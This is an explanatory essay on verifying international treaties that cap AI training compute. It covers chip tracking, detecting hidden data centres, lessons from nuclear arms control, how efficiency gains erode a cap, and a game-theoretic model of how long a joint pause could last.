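That verdict is an extrapolation, because their data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them and deliberately exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, which is much of what AI does. A technology's position on these scales can also change. In 1964, when the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, Soviet military and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. Vaynman and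 Volpe think this change helped make SALT possible, apart from any improvement in satellites.

A compute cap would apply to every model regardless of its purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish weapons from civilian models. It would therefore restrict civilian work too, just as a joint limit on airliners and bombers between the world wars would have restricted civil aviation.

The cap does not solve the problem of integration, because one data centre may hold hospital records, trade secrets and military work. How much an inspection would expose depends on what the inspectors examine. Counting chips reveals a site's capacity, and checking a training run reveals something about the data and methods. Examining a finished military model would be the most dangerous and would carry a risk that missile inspections do not, because anyone who copied the model's weights (the numbers that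 training produces) would have the model itself.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight detailed proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements and found that they overlap heavily. All eight depend on controlling the specialised chips used to train large models.

New chips are the easiest part to verify, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also need access to Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, though thieves might divert small numbers in transit.

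Owners would have to declare the chips they already had. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and read their identification numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds a check on electricity. If a data centre draws more power than its declared chips should need, it may contain undeclared ones. This check can expose extra chips at a known site, but not a site that inspectors don't know about.

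The hardest step is to find out what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips that record their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
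- national intelligence

One way to verify a limit is to have a developer declare every large computation it has run. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on a separate, secured computer and compare the results. They then check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site could have done. A false declaration should produce a mismatch. But the check covers work on thousands of chips over several months, so it would miss small experiments. It also can't show what an army might later do with a permitted model.

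Much of the equipment for verifying a limit does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but they expect cheats to get around the chip-based methods until research has advanced considerably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and similarly finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still at the research stage.

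Another obstacle to verification is that neither side will want to rely on processors the other could have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without relying on processors that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the computation was allowed.

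*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. This is technically the most reliable method, but it may also be the least acceptable politically, especially for chips that an army depends on.

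| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chips that never reach a registered site | Chips sold earlier, small thefts |
| Auditing declared sites | Missing or extra chips there | Chips elsewhere |
| Checking training runs | False claims about what chips did | Small experiments, a model's later use |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Large sites with visible cooling | Small or well-hidden sites |

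### Finding hidden data centres

Researchers measure a data centre's size in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Satellites can usually spot such a site. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use ordinary air-cooled units. One equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable external cooling.

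Paper records help trace AI chips but leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They write that if a government deliberately hid its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can find depends on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

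Whether such a site matters depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals specify one, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations for a single training run. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a hidden site achieved 40% of that speed, it would reach the proposed caps in about these times:

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
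| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A strict cap would be easy to break at a secret site small enough that satellites might miss it. Breaking a looser cap would require a much larger site, but that cap would also allow much more capable models. As training methods improve, governments must lower the cap to block the same capabilities, and smaller hidden sites then become a threat.

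### The nuclear comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspectors handled a similar problem. The strongest systems for monitoring non-proliferation, American–Russian arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures, although few states have seriously tested them.

An earlier system, the first comprehensive safeguards agreements, did much worse. Inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that a country had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Some of Iraq's work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. When Iraq's secret work came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, governments gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites.

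Baker concludes that AI monitoring could start with an incomplete system if it has flexible powers and can grow. All the strongest nuclear monitoring systems replaced weaker ones. Baker also thinks the need for secrecy is manageable. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Engineers would have to invent something equivalent for AI chips, so that inspectors could confirm that a rule was being followed without seeing the data or the model.

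Baker's optimism applies only to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on that invention. Other differences make AI limits harder to verify than nuclear ones. Inspectors who took samples at three suspected sites in Iran found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain, but a finished computation leaves no comparable residue in a building. Verification can also be slow. At the end of 2021, nuclear inspectors were still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under the stronger agreements had undeclared nuclear activities. Such delays may be tolerable when a weapons programme takes years, but an AI developer might need only months.

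### What a compute cap leaves free

Even perfect inspections would not stop AI from improving. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states that a cap on training compute would not pause development, because data and training methods would continue to improve. SALT I left the same kind of gap when it limited missile launchers but not MIRVs, which allowed one missile to carry several warheads.

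Suppose a treaty holds the largest training run at its present size, and training methods double in efficiency each year. After three years, a run of the permitted size would achieve as much as one eight times larger would have achieved at the start:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If compute would also have grown fourfold a year without the treaty, the gain would have been:

(2 × 4)³ = 512

These rates are round numbers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, and that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At Epoch's rates, training compute adjusted for efficiency would grow 23-fold in three years under the cap and 1,400- to 2,800-fold without it. Both estimates describe a period before AI systems did much of the research, so efficiency may be improving faster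 now. Growth in adjusted compute is also not the same as growth in military power.

The eightfold gain is not channelling in itself, because the improvements in efficiency would have happened anyway. Channelling begins if researchers who can no longer build larger models put more effort into better methods. Counted in doublings, the cap in the first example removes six doublings of compute (4³ = 2⁶). The displacement share is the part of those six that extra efficiency replaces:

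| Efficiency under the cap | Gain after three years | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|
| Still doubles each year | 8-fold | 0% |
| Triples each year | 27-fold | 29% |
| Rises by half each year | 3.4-fold | −21% |

The last row is possible because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, collects evidence on both sides. Developers discovered about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could find every set of eight H100s in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important ideas help much more at large scale. A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency research somewhat while making the remaining research more valuable, and nobody has measured which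 effect is larger.

Scher proposes limiting AI research as well, and lists 28 ways to check compliance, including AI review of developers' code and searches under international warrants. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, which would make monitoring them feasible. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut their effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Monitoring people would become less useful as AI systems took over the research, because programs can be copied and are easier to hide than scientists.

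A developer can also improve results by using more compute to run a model, either letting it work longer on each question or running many copies at once. The 2025 draft treaty would allow existing AI services to continue, and suggests slowing the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not easily train a large one. A military could then run more copies to examine more satellite images or search more software for weaknesses. Use and training also overlap, because a developer can have a model produce thousands of solutions and train it on the best ones. The draft therefore sets a separate, lower cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models.

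A developer can also get around a cap by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which usually takes less compute than learning the same skills from scratch. Developers could keep copying models trained before the cap for years. Copying would become less useful over time if the strongest models stopped improving, because there would be less left to copy.

Much military AI would not need any of these methods. Software that recognises vehicles from a drone has to run on a small processor, and training it may take far less compute than even the strictest proposed cap would allow. The cap would mainly affect general models like those that armed forces want for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

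### How long could a pause hold?

Some proposals go further and would halt all improvement in the most advanced AI for several years. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models such a pause between two AI powers, one six months ahead of the other. At first, the follower makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. Gan inferred that share from the model's other assumptions and did not measure it.

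If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. This sets the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the secret programme and restart its own before the rival's advance becomes decisive. If restarting takes a month, the leader has a month less to discover the programme.

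During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader would have less time to react even though its visible advantage had not changed.

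To find out when this would end cooperation, Gan gives each country's possible outcomes a value. Both pausing is worth 2.5 to each, and both racing is worth 1.0. A country that gets away with a secret advance receives 3.2, and one caught in time is back in the race, at 1.0. Cheating does not pay if p, the chance of being caught in time, satisfies:

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. When the response window shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to reach 32%, so the cost of monitoring rises. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing.

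| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Changing the assumptions moves that date considerably:

| Assumption | Cooperation possible until |
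|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. In the case with cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8. After that date, a side that cheated could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

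The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring, and fixed the follower's window for catching a cheating leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, the main date can fall to month 12.4. Gan also assumes that it is decisive if the follower overtakes the paused leader, but in the same simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A 32% chance of timely discovery is only enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery in time, which a cautious rival might not accept.

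Gan's example covers frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general systems, but no specifically military AI such as drones or targeting software. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the transparency–security trade-off, which could change the result. Cooperation is impossible from the start if monitoring costs about 74% more than the example assumes. If governments considered the exposure of their data centres as bad as that increase in cost, they would never begin the pause.

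In the model, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing. This suggests that a treaty that stopped both countries from adding chips would remove that cause, though Gan does not calculate the effect. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include limits on chip production. Such limits would cost the civilian economy more than a cap on the largest training runs, and better training methods could still shorten the window.

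### Is a partial limit worth having?

Sceptics can build a strong case from these difficulties. Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would reveal too much. The best monitoring equipment is unfinished, and a determined government might hide a large data centre. Even an honest government could keep improving its AI under a cap. Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They favour cooperation with China, but negotiators who cannot measure the balance of AI capability will struggle to judge whether a treaty preserves it.

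Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability. A rule against letting AI start a major attack does not require anyone to inspect a data centre, but others can respond to a violation only after the harm has occurred.

Supporters of a capability limit can reply that it doesn't have to be complete or permanent. In the round-number example, a three-year cap still cuts a 512-fold gain to eightfold, unless effort shifts very heavily into training methods. Governments could use the time to improve inspections and safety research.

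The value of that time depends on whether the first country to finish makes the world safe for both. If it does, a two-year joint pause in Gan's simulations cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% in an unrestricted race to 7%. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause only cuts the chance from 99% to 79%. These percentages come from the scenario's assumptions, but the difference between the two cases is a reason not to treat delay as a solution in itself.

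Finke recommends a treaty with a fixed first term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for governments to raise the cap safely. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken so far. Open withdrawal would be less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side could start responding the day it received notice.

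A cap with a known end date can channel competition into preparing for its expiry, as companies collect chips, data and untested ideas to use afterwards. If the supply of chips kept growing fourfold a year, developers could have 64 times as much compute available when a three-year cap ended. Raising the cap in small steps would therefore be safer than letting it expire all at once.
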